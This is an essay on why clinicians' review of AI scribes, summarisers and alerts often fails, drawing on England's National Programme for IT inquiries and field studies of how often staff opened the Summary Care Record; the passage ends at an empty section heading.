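# Clinician workarounds and rejection as a failure of AI oversight in health systems

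## What human oversight of clinical AI assumes

Human oversight of clinical AI means that a person examines an AI system's output and can correct, reject or stop it before it causes harm. Hospitals and general practices use AI to write up consultations, interpret scans, summarise incoming letters and warn of dangerous prescriptions, and they usually assign a member of staff to check the results. Medical writing often assumes that this check happens. A radiology review from March 2026, *Clinical AI in Radiology*, defines "human-in-the-loop" oversight as the involvement of qualified professionals, which ensures that someone reviews the outputs, and corrects them where necessary, before they influence a patient's care. Whether anyone does so on a working day is an empirical question, and one that predates current AI systems. Hospital staff have long had to work with technology that others chose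 for them, including barcode scanners on drug rounds, pop-up prescribing alerts and England's National Programme for IT (NPfIT), the centrally run scheme of 2002 to computerise the NHS.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the experience of Rebecca Green, a patient who told her story to Australia's ABC. At her first appointment with a urologist, Green agreed to let an AI scribe document the conversation. A scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the note or letter. After surgery for kidney stones in March, Green read in the specialist's letter to her family doctor that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. She had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use would damage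 her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not establish how the claim got in, but wrote that it appeared to stem from an error in dictation or transcription.

A doctor was supposed to check the letter, but it still went out with a false statement and a clinical inference based on it. The published account does not establish where the check failed. The urologist may have sent the letter without opening the draft, skimmed it, or read the sentence about mushrooms and assumed that the patient had mentioned them. Each of these would call for a different remedy.

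The patient caught the error, and other patients have done the same. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the English patient watchdog Healthwatch, draws on 44 accounts sent in by members of the public. Several came from people who had noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. This small, self-selected sample can't show how often that happens, and Healthwatch acknowledges that it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

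### Drafting and warning

Green's letter came from an arrangement in which the AI drafts and the clinician catches its errors. Scribes and tools that summarise hospital letters for general practices work the same way. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that drafting tools turn the clinician from an author into an editor, and that editing afterwards has its own difficulties. The scribe finishes its summary after the consultation, so the clinician has to check it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. The clinician may spot a wild invention, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, and a sentence that turns a tentative idea into a firm plan reads perfectly well. Healthwatch's stories include such hard-to-notice errors. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and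 diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, one summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In another, a patient found advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Many hospital systems work the other way round, with the AI giving a warning and the clinician deciding whether to act on it. This is the usual form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient, using fixed rules, statistical prediction or a language model. The clinician has usually formed a plan already, and the software checks it, as when a prescribing system flags an allergy. A busy doctor who clicks past a warning keeps her own plan, whereas one who leaves a draft unchanged accepts the AI's version. Haste therefore makes clinicians agree too readily with drafts and pay too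 little attention to warnings, and a hospital that uses both kinds of system can have both problems on the same ward.

In both arrangements, a person reviews the AI's output before it affects the patient. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, from November 2026, distinguishes this from "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which the AI initiates an action and staff review selected cases afterwards. These systems offer weaker protection because the review may come after a patient has been harmed.

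### What staff do with a system they distrust or have no time for

Staff or their representatives can openly refuse a system by declaring that staff will not use it or by forcing its withdrawal, and managers then know about the objection. Silent non-use is harder to detect. Staff leave the system unopened or its output unread without telling anyone, and managers may continue to believe that the hospital has a working safeguard.

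A workaround is an informal way of getting work done that departs from the procedure a system's designers meant it to enforce. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 scoping review, adds that the purpose is to circumvent or temporarily fix a real or perceived block in the workflow. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) excludes one-off mistakes and temporary measures taken during system downtime. Under that definition, a nurse who keeps a private paper list all year because the computer is slow is using a workaround, but one who writes on paper because the computer is down is not.

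Researchers have never agreed on whether workarounds are bad. The 2013 review describes some writers who class them with errors and violations, and others who call them improvisations or innovations. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (2017) mentions clinicians who override alerts to get a critical drug to a patient as soon as possible, and physicians who deliberately order the wrong drug so that the alert will suggest the right one. The second workaround is ingenious and helps the physician, but it makes the data misleading, because anyone who later reads the log will count the order as an error that the alert prevented.

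An override is a recorded decision to proceed against a system's warning or recommendation. Silent non-use leaves no such record, but someone can count overrides, sample them and ask whether they were right. Unexamined acceptance is approval of an output without checking it, so the record shows a review that did not happen. It is the most awkward of these responses for a hospital, because a signature after one second looks the same as one after ten minutes of careful reading unless the software also stores the time spent.

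### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Clinicians acting in good faith can still fail at oversight because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues, in research on automated aids in general, defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring). It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in decisions about medication. Participants acted on false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared.

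A clinician who carefully weighs each warning can still make omission errors, in which she misses a danger because the system gave no warning. She has to find such dangers unprompted, and the presence of the system may have made her less inclined to look.

A related idea, automation complacency, concerns when people become less careful about checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once or when they are at the end of a shift. As the software becomes more accurate, it makes fewer errors but also gives staff a better reason to stop looking for those that remain, so a hospital cannot assume that its checks will stay as effective as they were.

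*Balancing Innovation and Control* (2025) presents human-in-the-loop systems as a safeguard against automation bias in high-stakes clinical uses. This is odd, because automation bias is a tendency of the human reviewer. The paper also suggests that peer consultants verify the AI's responses. A second reader may well notice what the first one missed, but that reader has also seen the AI's answer and is open to the same bias.

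Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings after many irrelevant or false ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) complained that people blame it for high override rates without defining it properly, and they distinguished two possible mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, which comes from too much work, overly complex work, and too much effort spent telling informative alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to the same alert as it is repeated. A hospital might address overload by reducing the workload or the total number of alerts, but it should address desensitisation by reducing repeated alerts.

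A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, uses "alert fatigue" to cover both an elevated override rate and a drift from deliberate to heuristic judgement. Combining the two can mislead, because a high override rate can mean that tired people are ignoring good warnings or that attentive people are rejecting bad ones. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one doctor described opening a patient's chart for another, specific purpose and getting an alert about resuscitation status. Dismissing the alert at that moment is a sensible way to order tasks, even though the alert may have been right.

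### When rejection is a failure of oversight

A clinician who reads an AI recommendation and rejects it because she finds it wrong for the patient is providing the oversight the hospital assigned to her. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings et al., 2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes a hypothetical cancer centre that trains its clinicians to regard overriding the AI as "a normal and expected part of the process". If clinicians at such a centre never overrode the AI, managers would have reason to suspect that nobody was reading its recommendations.

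Rejection becomes a failure of oversight when the clinician rejects the output without reading it. If nineteen in twenty alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who dismisses them all will be right 95% of the time, but she will also dismiss the relevant one. A useful test is whether she would have responded differently to a different output; if not, she has exercised no oversight, even if her decision was correct.

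Oversight also fails when staff bypass the review step itself. A department might sign off its AI-drafted letters in batches on Friday afternoon, or one doctor might clear the queue under a colleague's login. These staff have rejected the procedure rather than any particular letter, often for understandable reasons. Everyone who receives the letters still assumes a doctor has checked them.

The remaining case is an unrecorded rejection. The clinician read the output and correctly rejected it, so her patient is safe, but the next patient is still at risk because neither the hospital nor the developer has learned that the system makes this error. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* counts edits, overrides, acceptances and rejections as evidence about how a system performs, and Dennstädt and colleagues describe an imaginary centre that logs its overrides to look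 for patterns of failure in particular groups of patients. An unrecorded rejection contributes nothing to either. The organisation is responsible for this failure, and it would be harsh to blame the clinician, especially if the software offers no place to record a reason.

### The chain from output to correction

To catch an AI error, a clinician has to complete four steps in order. She opens the output and checks it against the patient, the chart or her own memory. She then recognises the error and corrects it, so that the corrected version takes effect.

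Human review is the last step before an AI-generated summary is filed, and in a London case it failed. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but Annie, an AI tool his general practice used to process incoming documents, produced a summary that listed chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, from a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The practice required a human to review every document before filing. An NHS representative said that a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses documents for the record, noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version by accident. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly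 inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

Because each step presupposes the one before it, the chance of catching an error is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(caught) = P(opened) × P(examined, if opened) × P(recognised, if examined) × P(corrected, if recognised)

All four refer to outputs that contain an error. Take some invented figures. Staff open 60% of the faulty outputs, examine 70% of those they open, recognise the error in 70% of those they examine, and correct 90% of the errors they recognise. Then

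0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

and about 26% of the errors are caught. Out of 100 faulty outputs, 40 go unopened, 18 get no real examination, staff read nearly 13 without seeing the problem, and about 3 fall at the final step. No single figure in the example is scandalous. Even four links at 90% each would let a third of the errors through, and a hospital that wanted to catch 95% would need nearly 99% at every link.

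The product also shows why requiring staff to open every output may not help. The requirement raises the share opened from 0.6 to 1, and if nothing else changes, the catch rate rises to 44%. But staff who used to leave outputs unopened may now open them and click straight through. If the share of opened outputs that staff examine falls from 0.7 to 0.42, the catch rate returns to 26%, and the hospital has replaced non-use with unexamined acceptance, which is harder to detect.

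The responses and tendencies defined above break the chain in different places.

| Response or tendency | Link that breaks | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Opening, though a system that nobody uses also does no harm through its errors | A public objection or a withdrawal |
| Silent non-use | Opening, or examination if staff open the output but leave it unread | Little or none |
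| Workaround of the review step | Opening or examination | Often a completed review |
| Alert fatigue | Examination | An override, or a dismissed alert |
| Unexamined acceptance | Examination | An approval |
| Automation bias | Recognition, and sometimes examination | An approval |
| Slip after noticing the error | Correction | An approval of the wrong version |
| Override after reading wrong advice | None | An override, ideally with a reason |

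A clinician who dismisses an alert out of fatigue can leave the same record as one who overrides it for good reason, and approval from automation bias can look the same as careful agreement. Counts of approvals and overrides are therefore weak evidence about oversight unless someone also checks whether the advice was right and whether anyone read it. Where the system's role is to warn clinicians, their review can catch only false or mistaken warnings. If the system misses a danger, there is no warning to review, and the patient's protection depends entirely on what the clinician notices unaided.

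Law and professional rules rely on this chain. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act obliges hospitals to assign trained people with the authority to oversee high-risk systems. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a US Federation of State Medical Boards policy that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Hospitals and practices also rely on the chain when they adopt rules like the London one, under which a human reviews every document. Preston and colleagues object that formal responsibility is not the same as effective oversight, and they call clinician review a "fragile safeguard". They argue from human-factors research and do not measure how often review fails. Their claim is that review can succeed in many cases and still not be dependable.

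The chain is hard to measure because studies tend to capture one link at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the doctors in a hospital open every output and examine 90% of them, while the other half open 20% and examine half of those. A computer log would show that doctors open 60% of outputs. A laboratory experiment that put an output in front of every doctor would find that they examine 70%. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 42% for the share of outputs examined, but the true share is 50%, because the doctors who open more outputs also examine more of what they open. The estimate can instead be too high if doctors examine more outputs in an experiment than they would at the end of a night shift.

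## Public inquiries into England's National Programme for IT

Public inquiries examine decisions made long before a clinician has an output to check, including which system to choose, what contract to sign and whom to consult. Between 2006 and 2013, NPfIT was the subject of seven main reports from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about the auditors' findings. According to these reports, the main clinical software reached few hospitals, which complicates the programme's reputation as the computer system that doctors refused to use.

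### A record system bought from the centre

Tony Blair, then prime minister, hosted a seminar on NHS computing in February 2002, and his ministers launched the programme that June. They wanted every patient in England to have an electronic record by 2010. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twentieth Report* (2007) describes a record in two parts. Hospital staff and GPs would use a detailed local record to enter diagnoses, order tests and prescribe drugs. A short national summary would help staff treating someone who had fallen ill away from home. The programme also included electronic prescriptions, digital X-rays, staff email, a broadband network, and Choose and Book, a service for booking first outpatient appointments.

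The Department of Health decided to buy the programme's IT systems centrally because local buying had gone badly. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), one Oxfordshire hospital had been running seven different pathology systems. Officials believed that a single buyer would get lower prices and systems that could exchange records. They set up a unit, which later became an agency called NHS Connecting for Health, and put Richard Granger in charge in October 2002. The unit divided England into five regions and gave each a main supplier. Four companies (Accenture, BT, CSC and Fujitsu) won the five contracts.

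The agency signed all its main contracts in under a year, at a time when procurement for a single large privately financed public project took 27 months on average. Bidders cut their prices by £6.8 billion between first and final offers. The contracts had fixed prices, and suppliers would normally receive nothing until a service was working. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, were not parties to these contracts, although their staff would have to install and use the systems. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the original plan was to have detailed records software in every trust by the end of 2007 and to add functions until 2010.

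The Output Based Specification listed the functions that suppliers had to build into the system. Officials began work on it in February 2002, put a draft out for comment from July to September, and received about 190 responses from suppliers, clinicians, NHS IT departments and others. Some 400 clinicians, information officers and IT managers then helped to refine it, and suppliers got the final version in May 2003. In the consultation, officials asked whether the vision suited the NHS's objectives, how to phase the functions, whether anything was missing, whether the detail was sufficient for procurement, and whether the standards were appropriate. None of these questions was about whether clinicians could get through a clinic or a ward round using the system.

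Clinicians also helped to evaluate the competing suppliers, but the Department chose to finish most of the buying before it tried to engage NHS staff more widely. It feared raising expectations that it might not meet, and it was short of people to do the work. The fear was reasonable, but by the time most clinicians heard about the programme in any detail, the Department had already fixed the specification, the suppliers and the price.

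### The 2006 audit and the evidence of Hutton and Nowlan

The National Audit Office's first report, published in June 2006, was very favourable. In its summary, the auditors commended "notable progress and tight control" of the programme's central parts. They put total spending at £12.4 billion over ten years, including £6.2 billion for the original contracts and £3.4 billion that would fall on local NHS organisations. The total included local and central spending that the contract figure had never covered, so the difference between the two did not mean that costs had doubled, as critics suggested. The auditors also found that the national clinical record was two years late, with a pilot due in late 2006 instead of December 2004.

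They treated winning the support of NHS staff as a challenge still ahead. A survey by the pollster Ipsos MORI in mid-2005 had found most staff favourable to the programme's aims. Opinion of its performance so far was worse, with 12% of nurses and 32% of doctors unfavourable. A series of polls by Medix, a company that surveys doctors, found that enthusiasm fell over two years from 56% to 26% among GPs and from 75% to 45% among other doctors. The agency objected, fairly, that the Medix respondents were self-selected. The 1,329 who replied to the latest poll were 1.5% of England's practising doctors. Even in that poll, 59% of GPs and 66% of other doctors expected the programme to improve care in the longer term.

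The committee took evidence on the audit on 26 June 2006. Digital Health's *CfH accused of 'sham' on clinical consultation* (2006) reports that two doctors who had held senior posts early in the programme appeared unexpectedly. One of them, Peter Hutton, a professor and anaesthetist, had chaired its National Clinical Advisory Board until April 2004. He told the MPs that "a senior person" had said he felt the consultation was a sham. Hutton had written to set out his concern that the programme was about to buy systems without meaningfully involving clinicians, and he said he was asked to resign within ten days.

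The "sham" remark is therefore Hutton's report of what an unnamed colleague felt. His own evidence was about the letter and its consequences, which he knew about first-hand.

Anthony Nowlan, a former director of the NHS Information Authority who had worked on the programme on secondment, said he had been asked for the names of hundreds of people who supported it, for use in official reviews, and had declined. He had spoken to ten of the people listed as consulted, and none remembered having any meaningful input. He did not deny that people had seen the specification, but he objected that giving people a document and collecting some views did not test whether the plan was feasible. When the Conservative MP Richard Bacon asked how much healthcare experience the people in charge of the design had, Nowlan replied, "none that I could see".

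According to *Doctors explain why they resigned from the NHS's IT programme* (Cross, 2006), a BMJ news report, both men resigned after being pressed to exaggerate how far clinicians had been involved. Accounts of the hearing conflict over who carried out the check on the ten people. The Register's *NHS IT charade re-played* (2006) reports that Hutton telephoned names picked at random. Digital Health attributes the check to Nowlan and quotes him on it at some length, directly after his account of refusing to supply the names, which makes its version more likely.

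Ten people are a small sample, even if the names were drawn at random. If a share p of everyone on the list had made a meaningful contribution, the chance of a random sample of ten including none of them would be about (1 − p)^10, which is still about 5% when p is 26%. On a list of 400 names, a hundred people could have contributed and the check could, with bad luck, have missed them all. The check therefore cannot establish that nobody was consulted, but it counts heavily against presenting the whole list as evidence of clinical support.

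Granger told the committee that the two doctors' statements were "not my recollection of events". He said that thousands of clinicians were quietly using the systems his agency had delivered, and that three doctors from the original team had stayed. Hutton and Nowlan had both left unhappily, but they rejected a suggestion of sour grapes. The MPs had no independent witness to the private conversations. Their one piece of evidence that didn't depend on memory came from QinetiQ, a technology company the auditors had hired to examine how the programme was managed. It found that a broad range of NHS staff had helped develop the specification, but that no record linked its detailed items to the people who had proposed them. The agency said that it had lacked the resources to keep one. Nowlan told the Public Accounts Committee that he did not find this credible.

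In their report of March 2007, the committee's MPs recorded the Department's claim that hundreds of people had contributed to the design, including 470 clinicians who had recently looked at requirements for electronic prescribing. The MPs thought the clinicians' work came very late, since the contract terms had been settled before it began. They also quoted the head of the National Audit Office, Sir John Bourn, who conceded that the top-down approach had not allowed full consultation. His concession carries more weight than a critic's complaint because his own report had praised the programme.

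The government replied that the criticism was out of date. According to Digital Health's *PAC report brings brickbats and bouquets for NPfIT* (2007), the health minister Lord Hunt said that the MPs had relied on a year-old audit, and that the programme had since made substantial progress and acted on the auditors' recommendations. He was answering the committee's report as a whole, not Hutton and Nowlan in particular. Even if later progress had made the audit obsolete, it would not have changed whom the Department had consulted in 2002 and 2003. James Johnson, chairman of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, accepted that much recent work had gone into involving doctors, but said many were still unconvinced that the system would be fit for purpose.

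### From delay to dismantling

The delivery figures in the Public Accounts Committee's 2007 report were far worse than those of the year before. At the time of the committee's hearing, suppliers had not installed the clinical record anywhere. Some hospitals had new patient administration systems, which handle tasks such as appointments and waiting lists, but these added no new care record functions. In January 2005 the agency planned for 151 hospital trusts to have such systems by April 2007, but by February 2007 only 18 had them. The Department had told the MPs in June 2006 that it would deliver at least 22 more by October, but by February 2007 it had delivered five.

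Some of the new systems also caused problems after installation, so any staff who then turned against the programme had seen it fail in use. The MPs listed missing patient records, extended shutdowns, breached waiting-time limits and significant delays in vaccinating children.

The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) estimated that care records would not be in every trust until 2014–15, about four years late. The expected total cost was £12.7 billion, scarcely higher than in 2006. Of 169 hospital trusts, 34 had received a system. Of those, 21 were in the North, Midlands and East, where CSC was installing an older product until its new software, Lorenzo, was ready, so these hospitals would have to change systems twice. In other parts of the programme, the broadband network was finished ahead of schedule and every hospital trust had digital imaging.

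The auditors also had a newer staff survey, from May 2007, in which 67% of nurses and 62% of doctors thought the systems would improve patient care. Apart from information managers, fewer than 30% of any group of staff had had a chance to shape decisions about the systems, but most staff did not think they had a lot to contribute to planning IT changes.

The committee was blunter in the UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009). Its chairman, Edward Leigh, said that essential systems were late or fell short of what clinical staff expected, and that many NHS staff remained unenthusiastic. Fujitsu had left after failing to agree new terms with the Department, and Accenture had handed its regions to CSC, leaving two suppliers to deliver a programme designed for four. By the end of 2008, no hospital trust had Lorenzo running throughout. The committee said that if matters did not improve within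 six months, the Department should consider funding trusts to buy other systems. The Department replied that it was pleased with the report. According to Digital Health's *PAC gives NPfIT six months to deliver CRS* (2009), it blamed the delays mainly on extra functions added to the system and pointed out that the delays had lowered current costs.

The National Audit Office was more critical two years later. In May 2011 it concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records so far did not represent value for money, and it saw no grounds for confidence in the £4.3 billion still to be spent. In the North, Midlands and East, the supplier had delivered four of 97 hospital systems in seven years. Spending on the whole programme had reached £6.4 billion, out of an expected £11.4 billion. The estimated total hardly changed between 2006 and 2011, although NPfIT is often remembered for a runaway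 budget. The amount of working software that the money bought fell sharply.

In August 2011 the committee reported that the Department had given up on a uniform records system. In the UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called the one-size-fits-all approach a massive risk and said it had proved unworkable. The MPs thought that the Department could have avoided some of the pitfalls and waste by consulting health professionals earlier. They also found that the Department was paying BT £9 million for each site, when NHS organisations outside the programme had bought the same systems for under £2 million. Later that year the coalition government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

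The contracts and costs continued after the programme was dismantled. In a 2013 report published by the UK Parliament, the committee found that two-thirds of the £10.7 billion of forecast benefits had not materialised by March 2012. For three of the programmes, including care records in London and the South, 98% of the estimated benefits had yet to materialise. The network, the imaging systems and other parts stayed in use. The committee's successors called the whole attempt "expensive and largely unsuccessful" in Wired-Gov's *DHSC and NHS need to move on from their track record* (2020).

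### Did clinicians sink the programme?

Clinicians could not have caused NPfIT to fail by rejecting it, because over most of the country and for most of the programme's life they had no finished clinical system to reject. The causes of the delay that the committee identified in 2007 were largely technical and commercial. In London and the South, a supplier had to adapt American software made by Cerner for English hospitals. Elsewhere, iSOFT, the company writing Lorenzo, was in financial trouble and under investigation for alleged accounting irregularities. Better consultation would not have solved either problem.

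According to Digital Health's *NPfIT scrutinised by Public Accounts Committee* (2006), Sir Ian Carruthers, acting chief executive of the NHS, told the 2006 hearing that the summary record was two years late because the Department had deliberately delayed it. Suppliers were struggling, he said, and the Department wanted clinicians to support the system. The Department also told the MPs that clinicians had asked for a pilot. Asking to test a record system on a small scale before national use is a form of oversight, and officials listened to this request.

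The contracts also caused damage, because the Department had assumed that every trust would eventually take the new systems and had promised to compensate suppliers if it failed to provide the expected business. By March 2008 it had paid £36.1 million under this arrangement. It would recover £29.1 million of that if delayed installations went ahead, but had permanently lost the other £7 million. This direct loss from trusts declining the systems was about 0.2% of total spending of £3.55 billion. The indirect effect was probably greater, because it is hard to put pressure on a supplier with a guaranteed market. By 2011 the Department conceded that ending CSC's contract might cost more than completing it.

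The best evidence of refusal in the inquiries is that trusts held back from installing the systems. Each trust's board and chief executive decided when to install a system. The Department could direct ordinary trusts to take the systems, but not Foundation Trusts, which have greater independence. In 2008 the auditors found that some trusts still doubted that the new systems were worth having. These trusts wanted to know whether the software was better than what they already had, how much reorganisation it would require and how it would affect the running of the hospital. According to the 2013 report, the Department could not find enough trusts willing to take Lorenzo.

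It is harder to decide whether these refusals count as rejection by clinicians. A board may refuse a system because its consultants strongly oppose it, or because its finance director has seen what happened at a nearby hospital. The inquiries record the boards' decisions but rarely who persuaded them. Refusing may also have been the right decision, given the state of the software. In 2009 Leigh said that trusts should not be expected to install records systems that did not work properly.

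Doctors openly resisted on one point, and they changed the programme without wrecking it. The original plan offered GPs a choice of two computer systems, which would have forced most of them to give up the one they used. GPs objected, and in March 2006 the Department announced a scheme that let them choose from a much longer approved list. Disputes over confidentiality and consent also helped to delay the Summary Care Record, the national summary that field researchers later studied in use. In both cases an organised group objected publicly, and managers could respond.

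Among ordinary staff, the surveys show signs of disappointment more than hostility. In the 2005 Ipsos MORI survey, people who disliked the programme so far commonly said it was moving slowly and missing its dates. The auditors heard in 2008 that the shortage of useful clinical functions had made it harder to engage staff. Every trust they visited had had technical problems, yet many staff had come to prefer the new system to the old one. This suggests that late and limited software reduced support for the programme at least as much as lost support delayed the software.

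Choose and Book is the closest example of a system that was delivered and then left unused. By January 2008 it had handled 6.7 million bookings, against an original forecast of 39 million. Take-up ranged from over 90% of new outpatient appointments in some areas to under 20% in others. The gap between areas would probably have been smaller if GPs had objected to electronic booking itself. The Department accepted that some GPs had had a bad experience, and it often blamed local installation or out-of-date hospital systems. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with GPs trying the service once and giving up without saying so. Nobody at the inquiries distinguished between the two explanations.

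The claim that clinicians made the programme fail therefore confuses their rejection of it with their exclusion from it. There is good evidence that they were excluded, especially that the Department bought the systems before it engaged staff. Exclusion probably made the programme worse, since people who knew the wards might have questioned a single design for such different hospitals. How much worse is a matter of judgement, and MPs were right in 2011 to say only that earlier consultation could have avoided "some" of the waste.

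In 2016, after the programme had ended, an official review for the Department of Health examined the question of engagement. Robert Wachter, an American hospital physician, chaired the review, and its report, *Making IT Work*, set out how NHS hospitals should try again. His group judged that NPfIT had been too centralised, had attempted too much too quickly and had failed to engage trusts and their clinicians. The group also warned the NHS not to take the lesson too far, because some things, such as common standards, need central direction.

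Wachter's group distinguished technical change, such as installing software, from adaptive change, in which people alter how they work. Adaptive change requires leaders to work over a long period with the staff who must make a system function. The group recommended appointing a national chief clinical information officer and training many more clinicians in informatics. It was advising on future policy and did not carry out a new investigation into which staff had stopped using which systems. Its verdict on NPfIT rests on its members' experience and their reading of much the same record as the other inquiries.

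### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are strongest on decisions and incentives. The dates of the specification, the terms of the contracts and the missing record of who had contributed to the design can all be checked in documents, and officials had to explain them in public. Testimony is weaker evidence, but it can reveal things nobody wrote down. Without the 2006 hearing, few people outside the programme would have known that a senior doctor had refused to supply names. In a later Commons debate, an MP was still quoting Nowlan's view that engagement is "not just about telling them what is going to happen" (Parallel Parliament, 2011).

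The auditors clear their reports with the department they are auditing, so the written findings are negotiated. Digital Health's *Criticisms of NHS IT programme were cut from NAO report* (2006) describes an early draft, obtained by the BBC, containing strongly worded criticisms that were missing from the published version after the Department's revisions. One MP on the committee called the final text the "most gushing" he had read. Bourn denied giving way, and Public Finance's *NAO was not pressured to produce positive NHS IT report, says Bourn* (2006) quotes him as saying he "was not ground down". Checking facts with the audited body is normal and often improves accuracy. Still, the 2006 audit is a poor guide to how bad the programme's problems were that summer, and the later reports, written after the delays had become undeniable, deserve more trust.

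None of the seven reports measured how often staff worked around a system at the bedside. The auditors visited trusts and talked to people, but they did not follow nurses on drug rounds or compare doctors' entries with what they had done. Their figures for use came from counts of installations, bookings and logins. In April 2006, for example, 208,990 people had registered for the smartcards that gave access to the new systems, and about 45,000 used the care records service each day. That daily figure would include a nurse who logged in and then worked from a paper list, and three doctors sharing one card would be counted as one user.

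## Field evaluations of the systems the programme delivered

The auditors had counted installations and logins, but two teams of university researchers studied how staff used the systems. Trisha Greenhalgh's group at University College London evaluated the Summary Care Record, and a larger group under Aziz Sheikh at the University of Edinburgh studied the introduction of the detailed record systems in hospitals. None of these systems contained AI, but the Summary Care Record could help a patient only if a clinician opened it, and clinicians must also open an AI system's output before they can catch an error in it.

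### How often clinicians opened the Summary Care Record

The summary listed a patient's medication, allergies and adverse reactions, which the software copied from the GP's record. *Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England* (Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues, 2010) used data on 416,325 consultations at out-of-hours and walk-in centres in three districts from August 2008 to January 2010. Each entry showed whether the patient had a summary and whether the clinician had opened it. The team also carried out 140 interviews and about 1,500 hours of observation, including 214 consultations.

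Clinicians opened a summary in 4% of all consultations and in 21% of those where one was available. These figures imply that, of every 100 consultations, about 81 had no summary available, 15 had one that nobody opened, and 4 had one that a clinician opened.

When a summary was missing, it was usually because the patient's GP had not uploaded any summaries. Fewer than 1% of patients had opted out. Two of the districts had signed up as early adopters in 2007, but by early 2010, 56% of practices in one and 24% in the other had not joined. Some clinicians told the researchers that they rarely searched because they would probably find nothing. Even in January 2010, when availability was at its highest, about two in three searches would have failed.

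Among the 348 clinicians who had seen at least ten patients with a summary, the share of summaries opened ranged from 0 to 84%. Some of the zeros may be due to chance, because a clinician with a 21% chance of opening each summary would open none of ten about 9% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the highest rates. Doctors and nurses opened summaries about equally often, and clinicians who did more of this kind of work opened them more often.

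Greenhalgh and colleagues call the clinician's identity the largest single factor in non-use, but in the district where they tested this, it accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Identity also doesn't explain why some clinicians used the system less than others. They might have had less training, a smartcard that didn't work, or a low opinion of the data.

### Why the summary stayed closed

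Observation of 214 consultations revealed reasons for not using the summary that the computer data could not show. Often the summary had nothing to add because the patient had a minor illness, wanted a certificate, knew the details of their own medication or had brought the boxes along. Sometimes the clinician could not have opened it because the connection was down, the terminal had no card reader or a new locum was still waiting for a card. Other clinicians had forgotten their password, or had trained many months earlier and no longer remembered what to do. Some did not trust the data, and some feared that a legitimate search would set off an alert about unauthorised access. The designers had added these alerts to protect patients' privacy, but the alerts put some staff off using the record altogether.

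The 21% figure therefore does not measure nurses' diligence. A nurse may leave the summary closed because the patient has just shown her every tablet he takes, which is a sound decision, or because she never looks at summaries, which involves no decision about that patient. The computer data record both cases in the same way, and the researchers list the reasons without counting them, so nobody can tell how many unopened summaries fall into each group.

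One hospital pharmacist chose not to open a patient's record because she was unsure of his consent. The patient was confused, spoke limited English and had a carrier bag of medicines by his bed. He agreed when she asked to look at his summary, but she doubted that he had understood the question. The software had an emergency override for patients who could not consent, but her hospital allowed only doctors to use it. In a busy emergency department, a senior doctor with a bleeding patient hurried a colleague off one of three terminals shared by about 20 clinicians. He then remembered that he had not asked for consent and used the override, but the summary did not show whether the patient took blood thinners, which was what he needed to know.

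Use could also fall without anybody objecting to the system. In one early district, clinicians took up the summary and then partly abandoned it. The researchers suspected that the cause was a change of premises, during which some staff lost their access rights and their cards stopped working. Use also dipped at Christmas and in August, when there were more locums and inexperienced staff.

Emma Byrne, a computer scientist on the team, explained the differences between clinicians more bluntly in *Expert view* (Byrne, 2010), writing that, crudely put, the more conscientious ones were more likely to use every source of data they had. She was giving her impression rather than reporting a measurement. If she is right, the summary did least for patients whose clinicians were already the least careful. Comparing patients whose summaries were opened with those whose summaries were not would then also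 mislead, because it would attribute the effects of more careful clinicians to the software.

### What clinicians did with an opened summary

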